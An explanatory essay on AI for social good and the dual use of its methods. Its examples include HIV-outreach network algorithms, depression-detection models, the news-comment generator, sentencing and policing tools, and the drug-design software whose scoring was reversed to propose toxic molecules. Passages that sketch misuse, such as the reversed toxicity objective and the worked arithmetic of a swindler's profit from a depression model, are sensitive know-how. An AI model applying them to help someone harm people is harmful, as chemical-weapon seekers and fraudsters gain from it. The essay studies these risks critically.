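# AI for Social Good and the Misuse of the Same Methods: Who Is Responsible?

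## What do “AI for social good” and “dual use” mean?

AI for social good is research that develops artificial intelligence mainly to address social problems, such as disease, poaching or homelessness. A method, dataset or model is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Work done for social good is often dual use. For example, a program that finds earthquake survivors in drone footage can also find people who are hiding from an army, and the researchers who wrote it usually have little say in who runs it. People in the field disagree about whether researchers, their universities, the conferences that publish them, companies or governments should deal with this risk, partly because neither term has one settled meaning.

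### Models and papers

Most of the AI in question is machine learning, in which programmers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a program that finds cows in aerial photographs, for example, they collect photographs on which somebody has marked every cow. The program predicts where the cows are, using many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure compares each prediction with the marked answer and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. After many rounds, the trained model can mark cows on photographs that nobody has labelled. Some systems need no hand-made labels; a language model learns mostly by predicting the next word of existing text. In both cases, training produces a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it, run it and often train it further on examples of something else.

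Counting herds from satellite images is a real project of this kind. Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, drawing on their work in a Microsoft laboratory, where they build models for conservation and aid organisations. They warn that a model trained on images with a resolution of 0.1 metres per pixel will probably fail at 0.5 metres, because each animal is then a fifth as long and wide in the image. Anyone who wants to use a trained model in a new setting, for whatever purpose, may therefore have to adapt it first.

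The text of a research paper explains the method, and many papers also come with research artefacts: the code, the data, the trained model, or all three. A reader who has the model can start using it the same day, instead of having to rebuild the system from the text.

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. They submit papers, a few other researchers review each one, and the organisers accept a fraction. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) cover machine learning in general. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech.

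### What counts as social good

Measuring AI for social good requires deciding what counts as part of it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) found problems with each of the obvious criteria. Social impact is a poor test because much of the research has had no impact yet, and some research that has had an impact did no good. A non-profit purpose is also a poor test because companies contribute a lot, and much of the work on transport, which most people would include, is meant for commercial use. Without an agreed definition, they instead listed eight application domains: healthcare, transport, public safety, the environment, agriculture, education, the fight against manipulated information, and social care together with urban planning. They thought the vagueness might be good for the field, as it had been for AI itself.

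By that measure the field grew quickly. Shi, Wang and Fang collected 1,176 papers published at a handful of conferences from 2008 to 2019 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords and removing irrelevant papers by hand. They found 18 papers from 2008 and 246 from 2019. Healthcare made up 32% of the 2019 papers. Agriculture, education and social care stayed small throughout. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the available data, since hospitals and traffic systems produce orderly records, whereas social workers and teachers produce interviews and questionnaires. If they are right, the number of papers in a domain depends at least as much on how easy it is to work on as on how much it needs the work.

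These are counts, not shares, and AI conferences in general grew over the same years, so part of the rise reflects the growth of AI overall. The collection also left out the specialist conferences on language and on computer vision (the analysis of images and video). It covered only work whose main purpose was positive. Shi and colleagues called malicious use equally important but referred readers elsewhere for it.

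Later counts tend to replace the list of domains with the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that range from ending poverty to building strong institutions. An earlier estimate based on that definition found that almost a fifth of recent papers in ACL's archive address social good. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from that estimate and widened the search to 309,208 papers that use language-processing techniques. It found that most social-good work appears outside ACL, by authors who seldom or never publish there, and that nearly half of this outside work concerns health. In a check of 200 papers, the study's automatic classifier agreed with human readers 77.5% of the time, which is good enough for the broad pattern but not for fine comparisons.

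The definition also changes what the field appears to be doing. In their 2020 survey, Shi and colleagues excluded research on the fairness and accountability of AI systems, calling these “second-order problems” about the solutions. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *NLP for Social Good*, count AI harms as one of their nine areas of social-good research. Across some 47,000 ACL papers, they found that work on AI harms and inclusion had grown fastest, while poverty, peacebuilding and the environment remained thinly studied. So the 2020 survey would have excluded some of this fastest-growing research.

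The newest branch concerns AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers that propose agents for social good and found that 73% name no place where the system would operate. Only 25% report a real deployment or even a small test. The survey used titles and abstracts, so some of the papers may well name a place in the full text. Still, much of this literature consists of proposals whose benefits are so far hypothetical.

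These ways of counting sort papers by topic and stated purpose, and none tracks what happens to a system after publication. The same is true of the description that Kshirsagar and colleagues use, in which non-profits, social enterprises and governments, rather than the market, define the problem. The label therefore reflects what the authors meant to do. Critics also dispute the word “good”, but even if everyone agreed on its meaning, a paper could meet the definition and still give someone else a tool for harm.

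### Three definitions of dual use

The term "dual use" comes from arms policy. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which wanted to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Export law still uses the term in roughly that sense. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) applies it to any item, including software, that has both civil and military uses, and to anything that can help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

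Language researchers gave "dual use" a different meaning. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, wrote that even when researchers intend no harm, their experiments “can still have unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives”. One of their examples is stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which can help establish who wrote a historic text but can also unmask an anonymous dissident.

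In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) wanted a narrower definition. They showed a draft to language researchers in a 2022 survey. Of the 48 who completed it, 56% agreed with the draft, but most found it vague. The final version is “malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent”. It excludes unintended harms, such as translation systems reproducing gender stereotypes. It also excludes tools whose main use is harmful, for which they give the example of software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend.

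An invented case shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a university group trains a translation model so that doctors can talk with refugees, and posts the code and the model online. A border force downloads the model. Officers use it in asylum interviews, where it mistranslates a rural dialect and an honest applicant is refused asylum. They also use it to read messages on seized phones, which their country's law allows. One commander uses it to find members of a persecuted minority and sells their names to the government they fled.

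Under the EU definition, the model is a dual-use item from the start, whatever the officers do with it, because soldiers need translation as well as doctors do. Whether anyone needs a licence is a separate question, which depends mainly on a list of controlled items and on what the exporter knows about the buyer. Researchers are not automatically exempt. The summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, lists them among possible exporters, and sending software abroad electronically counts as export. But the regulation refers to exceptions for basic scientific research and for material in the public domain.

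The regulation has stricter rules for surveillance tools that a buyer may use for internal repression. They apply to products “specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons”. A translator for clinics doesn't meet that description, but a phone-interception product built around the same model might. The rules therefore address acts like the commander's crime, the worst in the story, only indirectly, although a member state may add controls on human-rights grounds. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the regulation to identify its shortcomings.

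Under Hovy and Spruit's definition, the sale of names clearly counts as dual use. So does the reading of phones, if it hurts people, because the university group intended neither. An army medic's use of the model to treat a wounded villager does not count, although the medic's employer would matter under export law. The lost asylum case is less clear. Hovy and Spruit discuss systems that fail particular groups under a separate heading, exclusion. But one of their dual-use examples is software that entrenches standard language because it handles other varieties badly, which is much the same problem.

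Kaffee and colleagues object that this older definition excludes malicious reuse. That seems too strong, because Hovy and Spruit also mention censorship and generating fake reviews, both of which are deliberate. The confusion comes from the word “unintended”, which describes the researcher's intentions and leaves open what the later user intends.

Under the definition in *Thorny Roses*, the commander's trade is clearly dual use and the lost asylum claim is not. The phone searches are harder to classify, because Kaffee and colleagues centre harm on violence, which they separate from sanction, meaning violence that those in power perceive as justified. Lawful phone searches would then look like sanction, and a state could exclude its own conduct from the definition by passing a law. This fits poorly with the rest of their work, since the definition singles out harm to marginalised groups, and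 government surveillance was among the dangers that the researchers in their survey named most often. The definition also excludes tools that are harmful in their main use, so if the university group had originally built the model for the border force to screen migrants, the case might not count as dual use at all. Kaffee and colleagues can fairly reply that this would be a different problem, about what researchers choose to build.

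A narrow definition does have the advantage that people can act on it; Kaffee and colleagues wrote theirs to go with a checklist for authors. The disadvantage of a broad one is that it covers very different concerns. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) adopted Hovy and Spruit's version for a survey of researchers working on text generation. The 23 respondents named scams and disinformation, but also energy consumption, lost jobs in the creative industries and the decline of small languages. One respondent called the question ridiculous because matches and hammers have harmful uses too.

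The definition of dual use given at the outset, a capacity for both beneficial and harmful ends, is also broad. It is close to one of four definitions that Hähnel (2024) compares in *Conceptualizing dual use*, and Hähnel concedes that it is abstract. For published research, it has two advantages. First, it does not depend on whether the harmful user is military. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice because data and algorithms move between civil and military uses, as Longo (2026) points out in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for soldiers and rescue workers. Second, it describes a capacity, so researchers can ask whether their work has it before anything has gone wrong.

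### Misuse, accidents and bias

Even under a broad definition of dual use, different harms need to be distinguished because they call for different remedies. Misuse here means malicious or plainly harmful use of a method by anyone. Malicious use is misuse in which the user intends to harm others, as the commander does. An accident is a failure that no one wanted, such as when the model drops a “not” from a doctor's instructions and a patient takes the wrong pills. Bias is a systematic disadvantage for some group. The garbled dialect is an example because the errors fall on the same people every time.

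Better engineering helps with accidents and bias. The group can test the model more thoroughly, collect recordings of the dialect, or have the system give no answer when its confidence is low. Hovy and Spruit suggest rebalancing the training data and asking whether a false answer would be worse than none. These measures don't prevent the commander's misuse, which relies on the model working as designed. A version that handles the dialect properly would be fairer to asylum seekers but also find more members of the minority.

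Research on bias has become a large literature of its own. *Whose fairness?* (2026) gathers 692 papers, with yearly output rising from 53 in 2021 to 156 in 2025. Progress on bias is valuable, but it is weak evidence of progress against misuse.

Some complaints about AI fit none of these categories. Respondents raised the unlicensed use of copyrighted texts and the poor treatment of workers who rate a model's answers, but van Miltenburg declined to call either one dual use. Developers directly control both, and calling the treatment of workers an unforeseen effect of research would understate the developers' responsibility.

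Real cases can mix these kinds of harm. If the border force learns that the model fails on the dialect but keeps using it because rejections are convenient, the model is biased and the border force is misusing it. If it keeps using the model because interpreters are expensive and nobody has thought much about the consequences, "dubious use" is the better term, because the benefit is doubtful and the harm is easy to foresee, though no one intends it.

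## Why can the same method help and harm?

The border force in the example above could use a translator made for clinics because nothing in the model restricts it to clinics. A trained model computes an output from an input. The output is often a score, such as the probability that a scan shows a tumour. Sorting scores gives a ranking, such as a list of patients that starts with those most likely to have a tumour. A generative model produces samples, which are new sentences, images or molecules that resemble its training examples. Scores, rankings and samples are only information until someone acts on them.

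People give a method its purpose, and they can do so at three points. Whoever collects the data decides what the model can learn to recognise or produce. Whoever sets the objective, the quantity that training or a later search is meant to increase, decides which outputs count as better. Whoever receives the output decides what to do with it. A hospital could use a tumour score to call patients in for treatment, while an insurer could use the same score, produced with the same data and objective, to refuse them cover. Other kinds of misuse require a new objective or new data, which takes more work, though sometimes only a little more.

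### Choosing whom to inform

Many homeless shelters run day-long sessions on preventing HIV, but they can manage only three or four young people at a time, so they want participants who will pass the advice on to as many others as possible. *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* (Yadav, Chan and colleagues, 2016) presents HEALER, a program that recommends whom to invite. Shi and colleagues list this kind of outreach among the successes of AI for social good. *Influence Maximization for Social Good* (2019), a summary of Yadav's thesis, reports a successful pilot.

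The underlying problem comes from marketing. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos asked which few customers a company should give free samples to so that recommendations between friends reach the most people. The chosen customers form the starting set, S, and σ(S) is the expected number of people the message eventually reaches, including those in S. In one simple model, everyone who receives the message gets one chance to pass it along each of their links, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability.

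In a network of six people, A has links to B, C and D, while E has a link only to F. Each link passes a message in either direction with probability 0.5. If the message starts with A, A counts as one person and B, C and D add 0.5 each, so the expected number of people reached is σ({A}) = 2.5. If it starts with B, B counts as one and A adds 0.5, but C and D add only 0.25 each because the message has to cross two links to reach them, so σ({B}) = 2.0. Starting with E gives σ({E}) = 1.5. No link joins the two groups, so the scores for A and E add up to σ({A,E}) = 4.0.

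A shelter with two places should therefore invite A and E, although B has a higher score than E. Inviting A and B gives only 3.0, because A would probably have told B anyway and the two reach the same people. For the same reason, Yadav and colleagues object to inviting the people with the most friends, whose social circles often overlap.

Checking all 15 pairs of six people is easy, but there are nearly four million ways to choose four people from 100. Kempe and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which starts with nobody and repeatedly adds the person who raises σ the most. In the six-person example, it first adds A, which raises σ by 2.5. Adding E or F would then raise σ by 1.5, and adding B, C or D would raise it by 0.5, so the algorithm adds E (F would do equally well). Choosing four people from 100 this way takes 394 evaluations of σ.

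Kempe and colleagues proved that the greedy choice, though not always the best one, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible σ. The proof relies on diminishing returns. Adding a person to a large starting set never helps more than adding the same person to a smaller set inside it, because the message may already reach some of that person's friends. So with k places to fill, each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible result. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. On large networks, a computer has to estimate σ by simulating the spread many times, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

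HEALER handles a messier version of the problem, in which the shelter holds several sessions in a row, some young people refuse to come, and nobody knows all the friendships. It gives each uncertain friendship a probability of existing. If two people have a 75% chance of being friends, and friends pass on the advice half the time, the advice has a 37.5% chance of passing from one to the other in a single attempt. Yadav and colleagues show that the greedy guarantee no longer holds in this setting, so HEALER uses a different planning method, which they tested in simulations.

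None of these calculations depends on the message's content. With the same links and probabilities, σ({A,E}) is 4.0 whether the message is advice about HIV or a false rumour that the clinic reports its patients to the police. If people repeat the rumour more readily than health advice, the user enters a higher probability and runs the same program. Yadav's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019), describes the algorithms as “not domain specific” and suggests using them to prevent drug addiction or to publicise the grievances of farmers who read poorly.

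The user's purpose can also affect the calculation, because Kempe and colleagues let the user give some people more weight than others. If F counts as five people, F's score rises from 1.5 to 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and F replaces A as the best starting point. A health worker might give F that weight because F is at high risk of infection, and a propagandist might do it because F runs a popular news page.

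### Finding people who are depressed

Researchers have trained models to estimate from people's posts whether they are depressed. A helpline could use such a model to offer support, and a swindler could use it to find people who might pay for a fake cure. Both would want the same score for each user, so neither would need to retrain the model.

A mistake has different consequences for those who use the method to help and those who use it to harm. Suppose a model screens 10,000 users, of whom 2%, or 200, are depressed. It detects 80% of them, or 160 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 people. Only about one in four of the 650 flagged users is therefore depressed. The false alarms outnumber the correct detections because so few of the users are depressed.

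If each call takes half an hour, the helpline's volunteers spend 325 hours calling, including 245 hours on people who are not depressed. Some of those people may also resent a stranger examining their posts. The 40 depressed people the model missed get no call. The swindler loses little by writing to the wrong person and nothing by missing someone who needed help.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the swindler's messages costs five cents, one in a hundred depressed recipients pays $200, and nobody else pays. We can then compare the model above with a much worse one that detects only half of the depressed users and raises false alarms for 20% of the rest.

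| | Users contacted | Depressed users among them | Helpline hours per depressed user reached | Swindler's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 650 | 160 | 2 | $287.50 |
| Worse model | 2,060 | 100 | 10 | $97 |
| No model | 10,000 | 200 | 25 | −$100 |

A helpline would probably reject the worse model, since its volunteers would spend ten hours for every depressed person they reached. The swindler, who would lose money without a model, would still profit from using this one. A model can therefore be too inaccurate for its intended use but accurate enough for misuse, so poor test results do not show that it is safe to release.

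However, the model adds little when contacting everyone costs almost nothing. If messages cost one cent instead of five, the swindler earns $300 by writing to everybody and only about $179 by using the worse model. The model helps a swindler most when each contact takes some money or effort.

The British charity Samaritans had an app called Radar that scanned posts by a user's Twitter contacts for phrases such as “hate myself” and alerted the user when someone seemed to be in distress. The people who wrote the posts had not agreed to this. Critics pointed out that a bully or a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when a target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the service after widespread criticism and a petition. Matching phrases is a crude technique, but a more accurate model would not have solved the problem of who received the alerts, and it would have made a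 stalker's alerts more reliable too.

### Designing drugs

The rumour-monger and the swindler can both use a system much as it is. In drug design, misuse involves changing the objective.

Drug designers use generative models to propose new molecules, and other models to predict what each molecule would do in the body. The software combines these predictions into a single score that rises with predicted benefit and falls with predicted toxicity, then steers the generator towards molecules with higher scores. Designers can also choose training data that favours safe molecules. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, a 2025 review, explains that one kind of generator learns by imitating a set of real molecules, so choosing examples with low toxicity biases it towards proposing less toxic molecules.

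The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how someone could misuse AI drug-discovery software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the company's researchers had not thought about this before. Two of them, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, tested the idea by changing the software's scoring so that toxicity counted in a molecule's favour. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons and others that it predicted to be even more toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said that the work “wasn't any different from something we had done before”. The researchers stopped there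 and published the result as a warning in 2022, without the operational details.

King's College London describes the 40,000 molecules as highly toxic, which overstates the evidence. The company made none of them, so their toxicity is a prediction, except where the software had arrived at a known substance. A search for the highest predicted toxicity also tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. Drug designers face the same problem when searching for medicines, as many candidates that look excellent on a computer fail in the laboratory. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, more accurately describes the demonstration as showing how easily someone can redirect the software, which is true whether or not any particular molecule would have worked.

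Critics mostly accept that the reversal is possible. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls it trivial and says that practically everyone working in computational drug design already knew it could be done. They object that the list of molecules brings nobody much closer to a weapon. The models cannot reliably predict whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost. A usable weapon must also meet practical requirements unrelated to toxicity, which the score does not measure. Those willing to use chemical weapons already have known ones and little reason to want new ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, made a similar point to Scientific American about past weapons programmes, in which “what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice”. In the same article, Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns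 Hopkins University, replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

These positions are compatible because reversing the objective changes only one requirement and leaves the rest of the design problem unsolved. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that the method is dual use, but weak evidence about how much harm would follow. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban, asked a group of experts to examine how long the remaining obstacles will last. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that AI tools and automated laboratories may reduce the need for hands-on expertise, though such laboratories remain most common in advanced research settings. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a September article on AI and biological weapons, cites the 40,000 molecules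 as a reason for alarm but adds that quite a few scientists consider the present safeguards sufficient.

Some drug designers now acknowledge the problem in their papers. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on a new molecule generator, states that the same method could produce toxic compounds. The generator therefore includes filters that reject molecules with high predicted toxicity. However, someone seeking toxic compounds could use the same predictions to find them. Such a filter therefore protects best when users cannot access it directly, for example when the software runs on the developer's computers and returns only the results.

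### What makes misuse easier or harder

In all three cases, the calculation works equally well for helping and for harming. But a calculation alone harms nobody, and a misuser often lacks the other things the intended user has.

Private data are one barrier to misuse. Before HEALER, shelters mapped friendships through face-to-face interviews, which cost thousands of dollars and took many months. HEALER maps them through a Facebook application, but it records only friendships between young people who have registered. Someone who reads the paper to spread a rumour gets the algorithm but not the friendship network. If the researchers published the network too, they would give away the part that is hardest to obtain. This barrier is much lower for public posts, since anyone can collect them.

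A lack of data stops a lone swindler far more often than it stops an institution. A social media company already has the network data, and a government may be able to demand it. A police force may own the cameras needed for camera-based tracking.

Someone who misuses the method also needs access to the victims, and often their trust. HEALER's calculations assume that everyone who attends a session leaves informed. That is plausible when they spend a day with people from a shelter that also gives them food and a bed. A stranger who sends A and E a rumour cannot assume they will believe it. If each of them believes the stranger with probability 0.2, the expected number of people reached falls from 4.0 to 0.8, even though the algorithm still identifies the best people to start with.

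Distributing messages cheaply can make up for a low success rate. A stranger who reaches 0.8 people per attempt would reach 40 by trying the same thing in 50 similar networks, and the extra messages cost very little to send. Misuse that works through text is therefore easier to expand than misuse that requires a physical product, because someone has to make and deliver each item, and each step costs money and gives the authorities a chance to notice. That chance may shrink once customers can have a remote laboratory do the work, because monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment then gives only a partial picture, as the OPCW report points out. The report suggests that such laboratories check who their users are and keep records of what they request.

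Misuse also depends on skill, both in running the software and in acting on its results. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2026 paper, observes that anyone with a computer and a basic knowledge of coding can now use machine learning in chemistry. But laboratory work also requires practical experience, which people mostly acquire by doing it. The swindler with a list of depressed users needs hardly any further skill beyond writing a persuasive message, so making models easier to run changes more for fraud than for chemical weapons. However, the OPCW report says that AI agents can now coordinate several stages of design, evaluation and optimisation in chemistry with little guidance.

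Finally, who can use a research artefact, and for what, depends on how finished and how general it is. The greedy algorithm of Kempe and colleagues is very general, but it is mathematics, so a user still has to write the program, obtain a network and estimate the probabilities. Radar did only one thing, but anyone who could sign up could use it at once, including people who could never have built it. Many research models fall between these two because they work well only on data like their training data, as with the animal-counting models that fail on blurrier images. A general model with open weights gives a misuser both advantages, because it is ready to run and can be adapted to a new purpose with further training.

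These differences affect whether researchers should publish such work, and in what form. Withholding a finished tool most hinders people who could not have built it themselves. A government with its own engineers can often work from the paper instead.

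## Who decides whether a use is good, dubious or malicious?

In late September 2019, researchers at Beihang University in Beijing and at Microsoft posted a paper about a program that reads a news article and writes a reader's comment on it. Critics complained that the program would mostly serve trolls and propagandists. In a new version dated 1 October, the researchers named political manipulation as a risk and said they meant the comments to come from a chatbot that identified itself.

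In *Read, Attend and Comment*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019) observe that readers usually react to a point or two in an article and ignore the rest. Under a Yahoo! story about football rankings, for example, one reader asked why Brazil was third and another remarked only on England's place. Their program imitates this behavior in two steps. A reading network combines the headline with the body of the article and picks out salient passages, which can be single words or whole sentences. A generation network then writes a comment word by word, using the headline and those passages. If T is the headline, B the body, S the chosen passages and C the comment, the program multiplies P(S | T, B), the probability of choosing the passages, by P(C | S, T), the probability of writing the comment from the passages and headline.

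Nobody had marked the salient passages in the training articles, so the researchers guessed, treating a phrase of up to six words as salient if it also appeared in a real comment on the article, and a sentence as salient if it closely matched one. They then trained both networks together on Chinese and English articles paired with real comments, using errors in the predicted comments to correct the choice of passages as well. They rewarded the program for predicting what people had actually written, regardless of whether readers would know that a machine had written the result.

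According to The Register's *This won't end well*, the first version of the paper said that such programs could get the comment section of a new website started, make articles with few comments more enjoyable to read, and give chatbots another skill. That version did not mention misuse. The Register said that oppressive governments could use the program for propaganda and advertisers could use it for spam. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote on Twitter that its main uses seemed to be “trolling and disinformation”. The Register also thought the program was probably too crude to do much harm, since its comments were short and simple. The general-purpose language models of 2026 can write longer and more convincing comments on request, so this is no longer very reassuring.

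### What the amendment changed

The October version acknowledges that people expect other people to write the comments under news articles, and that organisations could exploit this on a large scale. It says that deployed systems may need monitoring and filtering, but defends the research on the grounds that developing such techniques helps people understand their troubling applications. It also makes more modest claims about benefits. The first version called automatic comments “beneficial for real applications”, whereas the October abstract calls them “a new testbed” for text generation. Microsoft told The Register that the September version was a draft and that the final one was already on its way, so the criticism may not explain every change.

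The October version gives a fairer account of the risks, but its promise of disclosure covers only what the authors intend to do. Anyone who rebuilds the program from the paper can leave out the label and get the same comments. Disclosure also weakens one of the original arguments for the program, because the owners of a new website want comments partly to make it look lively, and it will look less lively if every comment is labeled as automatic.

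The work is therefore still best described as dubious. The benefit remains doubtful, and the harm is so easy to foresee that the authors now describe it themselves, though nothing suggests that they want it to happen. Shi and colleagues took much the same view in January 2020, three months after the amendment. Their survey cites the comment generator as an example of AI for “highly dubious purposes” and calls DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women, outright malicious. They give no criterion for either verdict, which is a problem for the comment generator but hardly for DeepNude.

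### Judging the main use

The conference that published the paper, EMNLP 2019, could have made the judgement. It also accepted a paper on a program that predicts prison sentences from the records of Chinese criminal cases. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used the second paper to ask whether the conference should have published it, who should have decided and on what basis. They found that the reviewers had no relevant rule to apply. The call for papers covered matters such as anonymity, originality and duplicate submissions, but not the consequences of the research. In its 2020 call, the conference asked authors to discuss ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers over them.

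Leins and colleagues first examined the data, using questions that others had proposed for documenting datasets. The court records were public. The researchers had removed first names but left surnames and other details that could identify a defendant. The paper mentioned no ethics review. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset could still present that person as guilty.

The program's developers suggested that judges could use it to check other judges' sentences. Leins and colleagues argue that this intended use is the main concern and that dual use is secondary. They ask how much weight a judge should give the prediction and what biases the program has learned, and they suggest that arguably nobody should use algorithms for decisions about human freedom at all.

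Leins and colleagues consider a similar program, which predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation, closer to social good. Both programs predict the outcome of a case from a description of it. The relevant difference is presumably that the European court judges how a state has treated a person, whereas the Chinese courts judge the person on behalf of the state. Leins and colleagues do not give this reason, and they say that the meaning of social good remains open.

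Leins and colleagues doubt that the ACL, which runs computational linguistics conferences, should act as an ethical gatekeeper or has the resources to do so. Governments sometimes decide instead. In 2019, according to Leins and colleagues, France made it a crime to analyse judges' decisions by algorithm, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. However, a government is poorly placed to judge a tool that its own courts or police want to use.

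Kaffee and colleagues do not count software that predicts reoffending as dual use, on the grounds that its main use is harmful, and they cite Leins and colleagues. But Leins and colleagues wrote about predicting the length of prison sentences, and they present the case against such software as arguable. To apply the exclusion, somebody has to decide what a tool's main use is and whether that use is harmful, and people often disagree about both.

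Risk scores for people awaiting trial in the United States are a good example. Many American courts make defendants pay money to stay out of jail until their trial, so people who cannot pay remain locked up. Some data scientists, defence lawyers' groups and senators proposed replacing these payments with a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss the trial or be arrested again. They saw the score mainly as a way to free people. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018, later revised) objects that the scores make jailing people before trial look more legitimate, when the better reform would be to stop doing it. More than 100 advocacy groups came out against the scores in July 2018. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the scores for years, also withdrew its support, although their main use had not changed.

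### Objections to the word “good”

Green concludes more broadly from such disputes that researchers who work on social good seldom define it. They rely on feeling that they know it when they see it, and treat crime and poverty as obvious evils. As a result, the label covers both software that helps hold the police to account and software that helps the police predict crimes. *“Good” isn't good enough*, a shorter 2019 workshop paper by Green, compares the field's approach to a greedy algorithm, which can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, although a much better solution exists further away. Diminishing returns limit this danger when a shelter chooses whom to invite to its HIV sessions, but nobody has shown that social reforms work that way. A small reform can even block a larger one, for example by letting officials take credit for dealing with the problem.

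People inside the field were asking similar questions. At the same workshop, a NeurIPS panel called *Towards a Social Good?* invited speakers to disagree about who defines social good.

Green's selected cases show that the label can cover projects with opposite aims, but not how often researchers neglect to discuss their aims. Berendt (2018) tried to find out in *AI for the Common Good*. Berendt asks four questions about a project: what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays in solving it, and what side effects will develop over time.

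Berendt illustrates the questions with "the drug problem". This can mean that people take drugs, that people sell them, that users commit crimes or that users die young. Some people might even say that the problem is a shortage of drugs. A police force that wants to stop dealing may ask for a program that predicts where to patrol. Researchers in Scotland who wanted to prevent deaths used data to show how often drug users died of overdoses soon after leaving prison. They studied a remedy, handing out kits containing an antidote, and the number of deaths fell significantly. They compared the years before and after the kits arrived, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The remedy needed only some careful statistics and no clever software.

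Berendt then read 99 contributions to four meetings on AI or data science for good, held in 2017 and 2018. Nearly all pursued a single social goal and did not discuss other ways of describing the problem. Most took the problem from a partner organisation, such as a city council or a health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one described how several groups with different interests had helped formulate the problem, and one more mentioned that its partners had gone through such a process. Only one considered how people's reactions to its findings might change the situation it was studying.

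These counts are rough because the method was simple and exploratory, and 56 of the 99 contributions came from a United Nations summit, mostly as slides, which leave little room for doubts and alternatives. Some teams probably discussed more than they presented. These limitations are a weaker explanation for the role of the partner organisation. Berendt suggests that researchers who depend on a partner for data may hesitate to question the partner's view of the problem.

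Berendt proposes that outsiders attack a project's claim to do good, as security experts try to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Berendt admits that this is harder in ethics. Security testers and a system's owner agree on what counts as a break-in, whereas an ethical critic may fault a project for failing to serve a goal its designers never accepted.

### Public safety

Public safety is one of the eight domains that Shi and colleagues use in their survey to define AI for social good, so research on policing qualifies by its topic alone. VentureBeat's *no ai is not for social good* (2019) criticises technology companies for likewise treating work on health, energy or criminal justice as good in itself. The survey's public-safety examples include recognising hotels in trafficking investigations, predicting networks of offenders, detecting suspected pickpockets and deciding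 where to send police officers. Few people would object to finding trafficking victims, but the other tools could help some people at the expense of others.

Suppose people in two districts, North and South, use drugs equally often. Last year the police patrolled North more heavily and made 60 drug arrests in North and 40 in South. A program that learns from arrest records will rank North first. If the police now send 80 of their 100 patrols to North, and each patrol makes one arrest, the new records will show 80 arrests in North and 20 in South. The prediction will seem right, and the program will favour North even more strongly when it learns from the new records. Berendt points to simulations of drug patrols that produced this kind of loop, and to research on a remedy in which some patrols go to places the program ranks low.

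A shopkeeper in North who wants the dealers gone may welcome the extra patrols. A teenager there may reasonably regard the program as surveillance, because teenagers in North are now four times as likely to meet a patrol as teenagers in South, assuming the districts are the same size. Both views accurately describe the program's normal use.

Green argues that the law and the police have already decided which offences count, so better data would not settle the matter. Green writes that employers who illegally withhold wages take more money in total than all other thieves, but the police rarely pursue them, so they are missing from crime predictions. Green also criticises a project at the University of Southern California's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, whose researchers introduced their work with examples of terrorist organisations and then moved on to street gangs. They used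 Los Angeles police records to build a program that classifies crimes as gang-related, although such records are notoriously biased. When critics objected, a senior author replied, “It's basic research.” That reply is hard to reconcile with calling the work “social good”, which is a claim about what the research will do for people.

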